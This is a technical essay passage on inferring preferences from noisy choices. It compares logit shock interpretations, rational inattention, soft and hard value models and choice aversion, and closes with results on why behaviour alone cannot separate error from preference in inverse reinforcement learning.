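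The weights are also the ones an economist would estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum causal entropy and Rust's two-loop method are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. An analyst who believed that Zurcher had hidden information could therefore estimate the same replacement cost from his record as one who had no view about him.

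### The worst-case guarantee

The case for maximum entropy is partly intuitive and partly formal. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p(a) to the road the driver took receives a penalty of −log p(a), known as log loss. In the maximum entropy forecast, log p(a) rises linearly with the minutes saved. The expected penalty therefore depends on the driver's true habits only through the average trip time, which the analyst knows. It is 0.90 for every split of trips that averages 25 minutes.

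No other forecast guarantees an expected penalty this low. If the driver splits trips 61.6/26.8/11.6, any other forecast has an expected penalty above 0.90, because forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. Other forecasts can do much worse under other splits. For example, a forecast of 70%, 10% and 20% also has the right average, but its expected penalty is 1.33 if the driver splits trips evenly between the two faster roads.

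Gleave and Toyer describe this as a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2013) traces this robust view of the principle to Topsøe (1979) and Grünwald and Dawid (2004).

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) calls the chosen policy the "least biased explanation of the data". The policy is least biased only relative to the analyst's list of features and options. Suppose the slowest road has two lanes, and the analyst lists them as separate options. The driver's behavior and the 25-minute average stay the same, but θ rises from 0.83 to 1.10.

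### Why a multiplier is not yet a motive

Matching features also guarantees that a policy earns the same reward as the person it imitates, whatever the weights are, provided that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. A machine that matches the driver's average trip time does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even if θ is nothing like the driver's true concern for time. Successful imitation is therefore no evidence that the weights are right.

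Gleave and Toyer say they are "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting the multipliers as reward weights, because the equations resemble those of a reward maximiser. The resemblance is weak evidence, since *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that every distribution of this exponential form is the maximum entropy distribution for some set of averages. The bell curve, for example, has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance. A bell curve fitted to the heights of trees also has multipliers, but they don't represent anyone's preferences. Similarly, if an employer assigned the driver's road each morning by a lottery with probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, the analyst would still find θ = 0.83, although the driver had no choice.

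To predict the effect of a change, the analyst must assume something about the driver. If a new tunnel cuts the trip on the slowest road from 40 minutes to 20, the analyst no longer knows the average trip time, which Jaynes's principle requires. Keeping θ at 0.83, the analyst would forecast that 41% of trips will use the improved road. But θ will stay the same only if it reflects something stable about the driver, such as how much the driver cares about time.

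Gleave and Toyer assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. They say the bonus lets an algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which is the error reading. They also note that when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, as with most neural networks, the feature-matching argument no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well. Analysts who use such networks therefore can't justify the method by caution alone.

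### An agent who wants to be random

If the entropy bonus belongs to the agent, we need to explain why a person would want it. Rawat and Rust doubted that people would, because they thought people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings, but there are several possible replies.

People sometimes randomise on purpose, which might suggest a taste for entropy. A guard who varies the patrol route is harder to rob, and someone torn between two restaurants may be happy to toss a coin. But the guard values safety, which an analyst could include in the reward. A wish for variety does not fit the formula well either. A driver who takes B every fourth morning without fail gets variety, but the entropy is zero once the analyst knows the schedule. A real taste for entropy would also have strange effects. With σ at 1, a driver would give up as much as log 8, or 2.08 units, to reach a junction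 with eight identical lanes instead of one.

Another reply is that randomness protects against an unfavourable world. Suppose the driver fears an opponent who learns the driver's policy and then adjusts the rewards. The opponent must add bonuses b(A) and b(B) that satisfy

exp(−b(A)/σ) + exp(−b(B)/σ) = 1,

so making one smaller means making the other larger. The bonuses that hurt the driver most are b(a) = −σ log π(a|s), and on average they add σ times the entropy of the policy. A driver who wants the best worst case therefore acts exactly like one who values entropy.

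With rewards of 1 and 0 and σ at 1, a driver who always takes A can count on only 1, because the opponent can put the whole bonus on B. The 73/27 split guarantees 1.313. The mathematics is the same as in the forecasting game, except that now the agent is the cautious one. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* notes a similar resemblance between its optimisation problem and the preferences that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed in 2006 for people who dislike unknown probabilities. An opponent who responds to the policy is plausible for a smuggler choosing a border crossing, but less so for a commuter. The choice formula also depends on the particular constraint placed on the bonuses.

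The third reply is that precision takes effort. Subtracting the constant σ log 2 from the two-route objective leaves the best policy unchanged and turns the entropy bonus into a control cost:

expected reward − σ · (log 2 − H(π)).

Choosing at random now carries no penalty, while always taking A carries a penalty of 0.693 and the 73/27 split a penalty of 0.111. The driver doesn't have to enjoy randomness in this version. The driver takes B on some mornings because avoiding it every time would take more care than it is worth.

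This reply is the most believable of the three for an ordinary commuter, but it assumes that people who make no effort choose at random, when a driver who isn't paying attention usually takes their normal route.

### Paying to learn what the options are worth

Rational inattention addresses this problem by making the cost depend on what the agent normally does. The theory, which grew out of work by Sims (2003), assumes that people can learn what their options are worth, but that learning takes time, money or effort. Matějka and McKay (2015) connected it to the logit formula in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*.

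Let s now be the state that determines each road's payoff this morning, and let u(s,a) be the payoff of road a in state s. The driver knows how often each state occurs but not which one holds today. Here the analyst may know more than the driver, for example from traffic records the driver had no time to read, whereas on the unobserved-state reading the driver knows more than the analyst.

Let p(a) be how often the driver takes road a over all mornings. The information cost is the price of information, λ, times a quantity called mutual information:

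λ · E[Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/p(a))],

where E averages over kinds of morning. The cost is zero if the driver behaves the same way whatever the roads pay, and it grows as the driver's choices track the payoffs more closely.

The driver chooses π(a|s) to maximise the average payoff minus this cost. Raising π(a|s) slightly adds u(s,a) to the payoff and λ log(π(a|s)/p(a)) to the cost. (It also raises p(a), but that effect is the same for every road and cancels out.) At the best policy, the difference between the two must be equal for all roads the driver ever takes, which gives

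π(a|s) = p(a) exp(u(s,a)/λ) / Σ p(b) exp(u(s,b)/λ).

The overall frequency p(a) must also equal the average of π(a|s) over all mornings. The result is a logit formula in which each option starts with an advantage or handicap of λ log p(a).

If λ = 1 and a driver chooses A on 80% of all mornings, the driver still chooses A 80% of the time on mornings when A and B have equal payoffs, because the payoffs cancel. An analyst who fits a plain logit to those mornings sees odds of 4 to 1 and credits A with log 4, or 1.39 units, of value it does not have. The table includes those mornings in a complete example that satisfies the consistency condition.

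| Kind of morning | Share of mornings | True advantage of A | Trips on A | Advantage in a plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 34% | 1.39 | 94% | 2.77 |
| The roads pay the same | 50% | 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| B is better | 16% | −1.39 | 50% | 0 |

The plain logit overstates A by 1.39 in every row. When B is truly better, the analyst concludes that the driver is indifferent.

The driver's behaviour is still sensible. If B's payoff counts as zero, always taking A would earn 0.25 units on average, while the driver's choices earn 0.33. Subtracting 0.06 for the attention they require leaves 0.27, slightly more than always taking A. On mornings when B is better, half the driver's choices are mistakes in hindsight, but the extra attention needed to prevent them would outweigh the gain.

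### Telling attention from taste

The analyst can correct the estimates by subtracting log(0.8/0.2) from each log odds, but only if rational inattention is the right model. A driver with ordinary Gumbel shocks and a constant preference for A worth 1.39 units would produce the same table. The differences between rows are correct under either explanation, so A's advantage does rise by 1.39 from one kind of morning to the next.

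The two explanations make different predictions when the mix of mornings changes. Suppose each road is now better on a quarter of mornings and they are equally good on the other half. A driver who likes A would behave as before on each kind of morning. A rationally inattentive driver would stop favouring A, and when the roads are equally good would take it 50% of the time instead of 80%.

Suppose the two roads differ on half of all mornings. If B is better on at most 10% of all mornings and A is better on the rest of that half, the inattentive driver stops checking and always takes A. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* describes the options an agent sometimes chooses as the consideration set, and every other option has a choice probability of exactly zero. Gumbel shocks give every option with a finite value a positive probability, so a plain logit would have to give B a value of minus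 infinity, even though B may be the better road one morning in ten.

In this model, adding an option can even raise the share of an existing one. Suppose half of all mornings are windy, A is always worth 0, and a sheltered road B is worth 0.41 on windy mornings and −1.39 on calm ones. With λ at 1, the driver never takes B, because the possible gain is too small to justify checking the weather. Now a ferry opens that is worth 2.30 in calm weather and −2.30 in wind. Checking the weather becomes worthwhile, and the driver who finds wind usually takes B. The share of trips on B rises from zero to 48%. In a random utility model, a new option cannot raise the share of an old one, because it leaves the old options' values and shocks unchanged.

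Adding the parallel lane from the earlier example also has a different effect here. If the driver knows that B's two lanes are always equally good, there is nothing to learn by comparing them. Together the two lanes are then chosen as often as B was before, and A is chosen as often as it was.

### Other costs of attention

Mutual information is only one way to measure the cost of learning. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* replaces entropy with the generalized entropy of any random utility model that adds shocks to values. It proves that each such model has a rational inattention counterpart with the same choice probabilities. The payoffs in the two models differ by a constant for each option, as they did in the 80/20 example. The result covers models with correlated shocks, and it holds for each person separately, so it extends to mixed logit.

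Limited attention can explain correlated shocks, because learning about one option can also inform the agent about others. A shopper who looks at one vegetable learns something about the freshness of the others on the shelf. In a simulated example, an agent chooses among five options, split into a group of three and a group of two, with values drawn independently between 0 and 1. The effort of learning about the options is either separate for each or partly shared within each group. When it is separate, the agent picks each option 20% of the time and finds the best one 28% of the time. When it is partly shared, the agent finds the best one 35% of the time, but picks each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each in the smaller group only 17%. An analyst who ignored attention would conclude that people prefer the options in the larger group, although the values in both groups come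 from the same distribution.

Because of this equivalence, a good fit to choices from a fixed set of options, with a fixed mix of situations, cannot show whether the randomness comes from shocks or from limited attention. The equivalence does not cover every cost of information, and models with other costs may produce choices that no random utility model can match. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) builds on Matějka and McKay's work to develop a flexible class of models for rationally inattentive agents.

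All of this concerns a single decision. Rawat and Rust point out that a sequential version has to include the agent's beliefs in the state, because what a person learns today remains useful tomorrow. A driver who discovers on Monday that A has roadworks until Friday does not have to find this out again on Tuesday. The driver's starting tendency towards each road then depends on what they have already learned, which the analyst usually cannot see. A run of trips along B may therefore come from one piece of news, but in the data it would look much like the lasting hidden condition that Connault found among the teachers.

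## Whether people plan for their future shocks

Hidden information, changing taste and error can all produce the same logit choices, but decisions made in advance can help distinguish between them, because they depend on what the person expects from a later choice. For example, a driver deciding where to live has to judge how much a second route to work is worth. The second route is valuable if the driver expects to use accident reports to choose between the two, but a nuisance if the driver expects to take it only by mistake.

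### Three values for one future choice

Suppose tomorrow's choice is between routes worth 1 and 0, with σ at 1, so the driver will take A 73% of the time. An agent who will see the shocks and receive them as payoffs gets the larger of 1 + ε(A) and 0 + ε(B). The average of that maximum is the soft value, log(e + 1), or 1.31. An agent who expects to take the better route every time, and expects no shocks, uses the hard value, which is 1. An agent who knows that 27% of tomorrow's choices will be mistakes expects 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0, or 0.73. Call this the error-anticipating value. The general formulas are

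soft value = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ),

hard value = max Q(s,b),

error-anticipating value = Σ π(b|s) Q(s,b).

The soft value is never below the hard value, and the hard value is never below the error-anticipating value. The difference between the soft and error-anticipating values is σ times the entropy of the choice. This difference, 0.58 here, is also the average shock on the chosen route.

The unobserved-state reading implies soft values, because the agent will act on information that has not arrived yet. Taste that changes from day to day also implies soft values, provided the agent expects to follow each day's taste and enjoy the result. If tastes differ between people but never change, there are no future shocks to plan for, and a commuter who always prefers B values the junction at what B is worth to them. The error reading is compatible with either of the other two values, depending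 on whether people foresee their own mistakes.

Econometricians use soft values, as Rust did for Zurcher. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) also uses them. Maximum causal entropy produces soft values too, but in that method they follow from the analyst's constraints and need not describe anyone's expectations.

Much of machine learning uses hard values instead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines Boltzmann rationality as the logit formula applied to the optimal action values, and gives Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method as an example. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same definition and lists causal entropy maximisation, which uses soft values, as a separate model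 of behaviour.

Rawat and Rust call soft values "internally consistent" and say that the Bayesian method treats random choice as optimisation error. The hard model is also coherent, but it describes an overconfident person, who slips on 27% of mornings and still plans as if every future choice will be perfect. A newcomer to a task may plan this way, but it is harder to believe that Zurcher did after 20 years.

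To speed up estimation, Rawat and Rust's survey has a method that splits each soft action value into a part from systematic rewards and a part from shocks. For tomorrow's choice, the systematic part is 0.73, which is also the error-anticipating value, and the shock part is 0.58. In longer problems, the systematic part differs from the error-anticipating value because the soft agent also steers towards states where good shocks are likely.

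Error-anticipating values are also harder to solve for. If the better of two options rises from 2 to 3 while the other stays at 0, the error-anticipating value rises by 1.10, from 1.76 to 2.86, because the agent also takes the better option more often. Soft and hard values never rise by more than the options do, so their equations always have a single solution. The equations for error-anticipating values are not guaranteed to have a single solution when β is close to 1.

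### What the same choices imply about reward

These differences also affect the rewards that an analyst infers. Suppose a person takes two paths equally often. The upper path leads to a single option worth 1, and the lower path to a choice between two options, each worth an unknown x. There is no discounting, σ is 1, and the analyst knows that the paths themselves carry no penalty.

Equal frequencies mean that the paths have equal values. With soft values, the lower path is worth log(exp(x) + exp(x)), or x + log 2. Setting this equal to 1 gives x = 0.31. With hard values, the lower path is worth x, so x = 1. (An error-anticipating agent gives the same answer as the hard model here, since choosing the wrong one of two equal options costs nothing.)

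An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of value can reverse the ranking of the options. If the person plans with hard values and the lower options are worth 1.2 each, the person takes the lower path 55% of the time. An analyst who assumes soft values infers that each lower option is worth only 0.51 and concludes that the upper one is best. A machine built to maximize this inferred reward would take the upper path. Conversely, if the person plans with soft values and the lower options are worth 0.5 each, the person again takes the lower path 55% of the time. An analyst who assumes hard values then infers that each lower option is worth 1.19 and ranks both above the upper option, which actually has the higher systematic reward.

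Unlike the soft model, the hard model always infers a reward for which the most frequent action in each state is also the best one. So if people do the best thing more often than anything else, the analyst gets the best action right even when the mistakes don't follow the logit formula. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Boltzmann-rational model is substantially more robust to wrong assumptions than a model of perfect choice, and that maximum causal entropy lies between them. This robustness concerns which action is best, and the inferred sizes of the rewards can still be far off. Skalse and Abate (2024) warn in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild flaw in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

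There is a general formula for the disagreement between soft and hard values. Let two analysts use the same action values Q. Each recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[value of s′].

One analyst subtracts the soft value V(s′) and the other subtracts max Q(s′,b). Let π_max(s′) be the probability of the likeliest action in the next state. The logarithm of the logit formula for that action gives max Q(s′,b) − V(s′) = σ log π_max(s′), and so

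hard reward − soft reward = β E[−σ log π_max(s′)].

The gap is zero if the next action is certain. With n actions available, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so the gap is at most βσ log n. Kang states the same limits as a bound on the soft value, which lies between the hard value and the hard value plus log n when σ is 1.

| Next choice | Extra reward in the hard model (β = 1, σ = 1) |
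|---|---|
| Two options, taken 99% and 1% of the time | 0.01 |
| Two options, taken 73% and 27% of the time | 0.31 |
| Two options, taken equally often | 0.69 |
| Ten options, taken equally often | 2.30 |

The models therefore disagree most about actions that lead to unpredictable behaviour. Even a small gap can matter if the agent faces it every month. If an engine has a 1% chance of being replaced this month and about the same chance next month, and one unit of σ is worth $826, the hard model makes keeping the engine look about $8 a month cheaper than the soft model does. This is trivial next to the $8,062 price of a replacement, but it is nearly four times the $2.17 that every 5,000 miles adds to the monthly running cost in Rust's estimates.

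The formula compares the models at the same Q. Choices show only the differences between action values within a state, so analysts must assume the level of those values. Two analysts who assume different levels may disagree by an amount other than the one the formula gives.

### Copies of an option

The parallel lane in the earlier example drew traffic away from A. In a sequential problem with soft values, adding a duplicate option also makes the junction more attractive. If the agent takes an option with probability p, adding an exact copy with its own shock multiplies the sum inside the soft value by 1 + p, which raises the soft value by σ log(1 + p). At the driver's junction, a copy of A adds 0.55 and a copy of B adds 0.24. The largest gain, σ log 2, or 0.69 here, comes from copying an agent's only option.

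Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Repainting half of a town's red buses blue doesn't improve its transport, but a model with soft values and independent shocks predicts that more people will want to live there. Hard values don't change when an option is copied. The error-anticipating value can rise or fall. A copy of A raises it from 0.73 to 0.84, and a copy of B lowers it to 0.58, because a second sign for the worse road gives the driver another chance to take it.

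Whether the gain from an extra option is real again depends on what the shock is. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, explain that every new option brings another chance of a good shock unless the shocks on some options are perfectly correlated. Two buses that differ only in colour and sit in the same traffic have the same delay, so the second adds no new chance of a good shock. Two jobs in the same town at the same wage may differ in ways that the applicant will discover and the analyst won't, in which case a second offer is worth having.

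Rawat and Rust consider it an advantage of soft values that they are sensitive to the number of branches. They observe that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives higher probability to paths with fewer branches even when total rewards are equal. If all three options in the two-path example are worth 1, the hard model predicts that the person will reach the upper option 50% of the time and each lower one 25% of the time. The soft model predicts a third for each. The equal split is sensible if the three options are distinct. If the lower two are nearly identical, such as a red bus and a blue bus, the hard model's prediction is better, so each model is biased in some cases.

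The problem becomes severe when there are many options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that if a person can buy one of a very large set of goods or buy nothing, the standard models predict that almost everyone will buy something. They describe Ackerberg and Rysman's 2005 proposals to let the size of the shocks depend on the number of goods, or to add a term to utility that depends on the set of goods on offer. They also cite Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), whose model allows options to be perfect substitutes, so an exact copy of an option adds nothing.

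### Choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki's own proposal leaves every single choice logit and changes only what it is worth to reach one. They call a set of options a menu. With σ at 1, the value of a menu of n options is

soft value − κ log n,

where κ measures choice aversion. Setting κ to 0 gives the usual model, in which every addition to a menu is welcome. With κ at 1, two equally good options are worth exactly as much as one. Higher values describe people who would pay to have fewer equally good options.

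The menu of routes worth 1 and 0 has a value of 1.31 − 0.69κ. When κ is 1, this is 0.62, which equals the expected reward of 0.73 minus the control cost of 0.11 in the model where precision takes effort. In *Recursive Stochastic Choice*, the 2012 version of their paper, Fudenberg and Strzalecki call an agent with this κ "error-averse". This agent differs slightly from one who only foresees mistakes, because it also counts the effort of avoiding them.

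The penalty is easy to omit by accident. Zeng and colleagues rewrite the same kind of control cost as an entropy bonus plus a constant that depends on the number of actions. Omitting the constant doesn't change behaviour if every state offers the same number of actions. If the number varies, omitting it turns a person who is indifferent to a second bus into one who would give up 0.69 units for it.

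Consider a person who has only option a and may add option b. The addition changes the value of the menu by

−log(1 − P(b)) − κ log 2,

where P(b) is how often the person would pick b from the pair. The person therefore welcomes b only if P(b) is above 1 − 2^(−κ). This threshold is 0 for κ = 0, 29% for κ = 0.5 and 50% for κ = 1. The driver, who takes B 27% of the time, is glad to have it only if κ is below 0.45.

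The same trade-off applies to choosing between a magazine subscription and single issues. Someone who buys single issues can skip the dull ones but has to decide every week. Leaving prices aside, Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that a person who would skip a quarter of the issues leans towards the subscription if κ is above 0.42.

Their main result lists the conditions that behaviour must meet to fit this model. One is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu. Another is that the ranking of future menus does not depend on what the person consumes today. A third is recursivity. Of two equally large menus, the person is more likely today to choose the one whose options would be chosen more often if tomorrow's menu combined both. Under a fourth condition, replica invariance, duplicating every option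 on a menu has the same effect whatever the options are and however many there are. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, behaviour satisfies these conditions, along with further axioms that keep discounting and κ constant over time, exactly when the model describes it for some value of κ.

The cases κ = 0 and κ = 1 satisfy different versions of recursivity. Suppose one menu has one option and another has two, and all three options are equally good. If tomorrow's choice included all three, each would be chosen a third of the time. A person with κ = 0 compares the total probability of each menu's options, 2/3 against 1/3, and prefers the menu with two, while a person with κ = 1 compares the averages, which are equal, and is indifferent.

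Choice aversion doesn't fully solve the red bus problem. Because the model keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives, the parallel lane still cuts A's share from 73% to 58%. The penalty also depends only on the number of options, so with κ at 1, adding a copy of an option leaves the value of the choice unchanged only if the agent chooses the original as often as the average option. At the driver's junction, a copy of A would raise that value by 0.14 and a copy of B would lower it by 0.17.

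### Deciding early or late

The value of κ also determines when a person wants to decide. Suppose someone can choose between two equally good holidays now or just before leaving. With κ = 0, choosing brings a favourable shock worth 0.69 on average, so an impatient person prefers to choose now. With κ above 1, choosing is a burden, so an impatient person prefers to put it off.

A preference for deciding early is strange under the unobserved-state reading, since people who expect to learn something useful normally wait for it. The model produces this preference because it attaches a shock to every action, including one that only commits the person to something later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki consider attaching fresh shocks to consumption alone, which makes people at least weakly prefer larger menus and later choices. But in that model, a person who would pick x over y 51% of the time tomorrow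 would always pick x if asked today, which they regard as a serious drawback. When shocks attach to actions, decisions about the distant future become more random. A utility gap of 1 gives a 73/27 split when the outcome is immediate. If the outcome is ten periods away and the discount factor β is 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.35 and the split to 59/41.

There is little evidence on what people prefer. Fudenberg and Strzalecki wrote in 2015 that they knew of no empirical evidence on how common it is to prefer larger or smaller menus combined with earlier or later decisions. They said they would sometimes prefer one great option alone to the same option among several awful ones. They also argued that, to the extent that people typically like to postpone decisions, κ should be above zero. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* has since applied the idea to transport networks. Still, applied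 researchers adopted the usual assumption that κ is zero because it is convenient, and no experiment on menus established it.

### What could tell the models apart

A record of choices in one environment cannot settle which value people use, if the analyst allows any reward function at all. For the soft model, set

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s).

The exponentials of r/σ then add up to 1 in every state, so every soft value is σ log 1, or zero. The action values therefore equal r, with nothing added for the future, and the logit formula returns exactly the observed policy. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. The hard model fits the same policy if the analyst adds −βσ E[log π_max(s′)] to r, and the error-anticipating model does so if the analyst adds βσ times the expected entropy of the next choice.

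The two-path example avoided this problem by assuming that the paths are neither pleasant nor unpleasant to walk. Without that assumption, an analyst who uses soft values could agree that the two lower options are worth 1 each and explain the person's indifference by saying that the lower path is 0.69 units less pleasant to walk.

An anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state, removes this freedom. In Kang's proof, σ is 1 and the anchor's reward is 0. The soft values then satisfy

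V(s) = β E[V(s′) | anchor] − log π(anchor|s).

This equation has one solution, which determines all the other rewards. The hard model has a similar equation, with log π_max(s) added on the right. With an anchor, each model gives a single set of rewards, so we can calculate how far the two sets differ. This doesn't show which model is right, because each model has as many unknown rewards as there are free choice probabilities and can therefore still fit any policy.

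To test the models, the analyst needs more known payoffs than an anchor provides, or a change in the environment. Suppose the upper path leads to one option worth 1, and the lower path leads to two options worth 1 and 0. People who reach the pair choose the better option 73% of the time, which fixes σ at 1. If the paths themselves don't affect payoffs, people take the lower path 58% of the time if they plan with soft values, 50% if they plan with hard values, and 43% if they foresee their errors.

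When the payoffs are unknown, a change in the environment can also show whether people plan for their future shocks. Suppose people take the two paths equally often, and those who reach the lower pair split 73/27. The experimenter then announces that the less popular lower option has closed.

| How people value the later choice | Share taking the lower path before | Share after the closure |
|---|---|---|
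| Soft value | 50% | 42% |
| Hard value | 50% | 50% |
| Error-anticipating value | 50% | 57% |

The closure costs people with soft values 0.31 units, and it saves people who foresee their errors 0.27. Both numbers come from the 73/27 split, so they hold whatever the paths themselves are worth, as long as σ is the same for both decisions and the closure leaves the remaining rewards alone. (Cao and co-authors, whom Rawat and Rust cite, proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. That result takes the model of behaviour as given.)

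One closure would not be enough to distinguish choice aversion from the hard model, because both could produce the same share. With κ at 0.45, the smaller penalty exactly offsets the lost option and the share stays at 50%. A second test, closing one of a pair of equally popular options, would distinguish them. The share would stay at 50% for people with hard values but fall to 41% for the choice-averse group.

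Lasting hidden information would complicate both tests. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study agents whose utilities can change over time in any way, and find that even this general model restricts how choices in different periods can be related. In their model, behaviour can appear to depend on past choices because those choices reveal something about utilities that persist. People who take the lower path may do so because they already know they like one of the options there. Their later choices would then be less random than those of people sent down the path by lot. An analyst who used the split in their choices to predict the effect of a closure would therefore underestimate how much the others had expected to gain from having a choice.

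## What evidence can separate error from preference

An analyst can determine a person's rewards by observing the person in two different environments, but only if the analyst already knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Without that knowledge, the choices are compatible with any rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and argue that looking for the simplest explanation does not help. An analyst who wants to know whether the driver takes route B by mistake therefore needs an assumption about what people are like, or evidence beyond the driver's choices.

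### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function, R, gives the value of each action in each state. The planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the person's habits and biases. The analyst sees only the policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π.

They let the analyst know the policy and the environment perfectly, so a lack of data can't be the cause of any failure.

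Each interpretation of the shock assumes a particular planner. If hidden information explains the trips along B, the planner is perfect and the reward includes the reason for each trip. If the trips are errors, the planner is imperfect and A has the higher reward every morning.

For any reward function, we can construct a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed policy π. Together, the planner and reward function fit the behaviour perfectly, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

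Suppose a driver takes road A on dry mornings and road B on wet ones. Several explanations fit these choices. The most natural is that the driver wants to arrive quickly and road A floods. But the driver might want nothing and take these roads out of habit, or might value this exact pattern for its own sake and follow it perfectly. A driver who hated the pattern but always chose the worst option by their own standards would take the same roads, as would one who wanted to arrive as late as possible but was very bad at it.

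A machine that had to choose a road for this driver without further assumptions could do badly. Suppose each road's reward lies between −1 and 1. If A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, always picking A loses the driver 2 units. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and co-authors that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

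### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose a program describes a planner and a reward that fit the behaviour. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns it into a program for the policy. The pair can therefore be only slightly simpler than the policy itself:

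K(p,R) ≥ K(π) − c,

where c is the length of the added instruction. The habit explanation consists of the policy plus a reward of zero, so its complexity exceeds K(π) by at most another small constant. No explanation can be much simpler than habit. The same argument covers the driver who values the pattern for its own sake and the one who hates it.

Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more instructions, so a model in which the driver wants to be late is almost as simple as one in which the driver wants to be early.

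Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible explanation is the simplest, the same explanation with its signs reversed is almost as simple.

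One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. A language could have a one-character name for the right explanation and only long names for the others. But someone would already have to know the right explanation to design that language. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the simple cases above, but an analyst could still use habit to explain the driver's behaviour on weekdays and a taste for the pattern to explain it at weekends.

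Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They observe that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be relying on his confidence. She would call in either case. If the analyst could see that she worked out the odds from the cards and called because they favoured her, it would be far more plausible that she wants to win. The analyst would still need to know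 what the steps in her reasoning mean, which is harder to establish for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

### Why the model of mistakes matters

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more practical version of the argument in 2015. He imagined an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called the task of finding a reasonable account of what that person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and he considered it wide open.

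A perfectly accurate model of an expert lets a machine imitate the expert. To do better than the expert, the machine needs a model of the expert's mistakes, which identifies the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". He also pointed out that predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

He accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The difficulty therefore depends on how far the machine is supposed to depart from what people already do.

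### What modest assumptions can recover

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a few modest assumptions could overcome the impossibility result. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An analyst who assumes that all errors are random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

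To separate error from preference, an analyst can start by assuming that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because the person's choices could be explained equally well by bad planning toward the opposite reward. One remedy is to include tasks where the analyst already knows what the person wanted. Another is to assume that the person plans fairly well.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of being knocked off course. Six of the 12 kinds of simulated people also had Boltzmann noise in their choices. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 grids. In the first version, they supplied the true rewards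 for 7,000 of the grids. In the second, they supplied none, but first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner. The table shows the reward a machine would obtain by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Simulated person | Network assumes perfect planning | Network assumes Boltzmann noise | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, no rewards known |
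|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Unaware of future temptation, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

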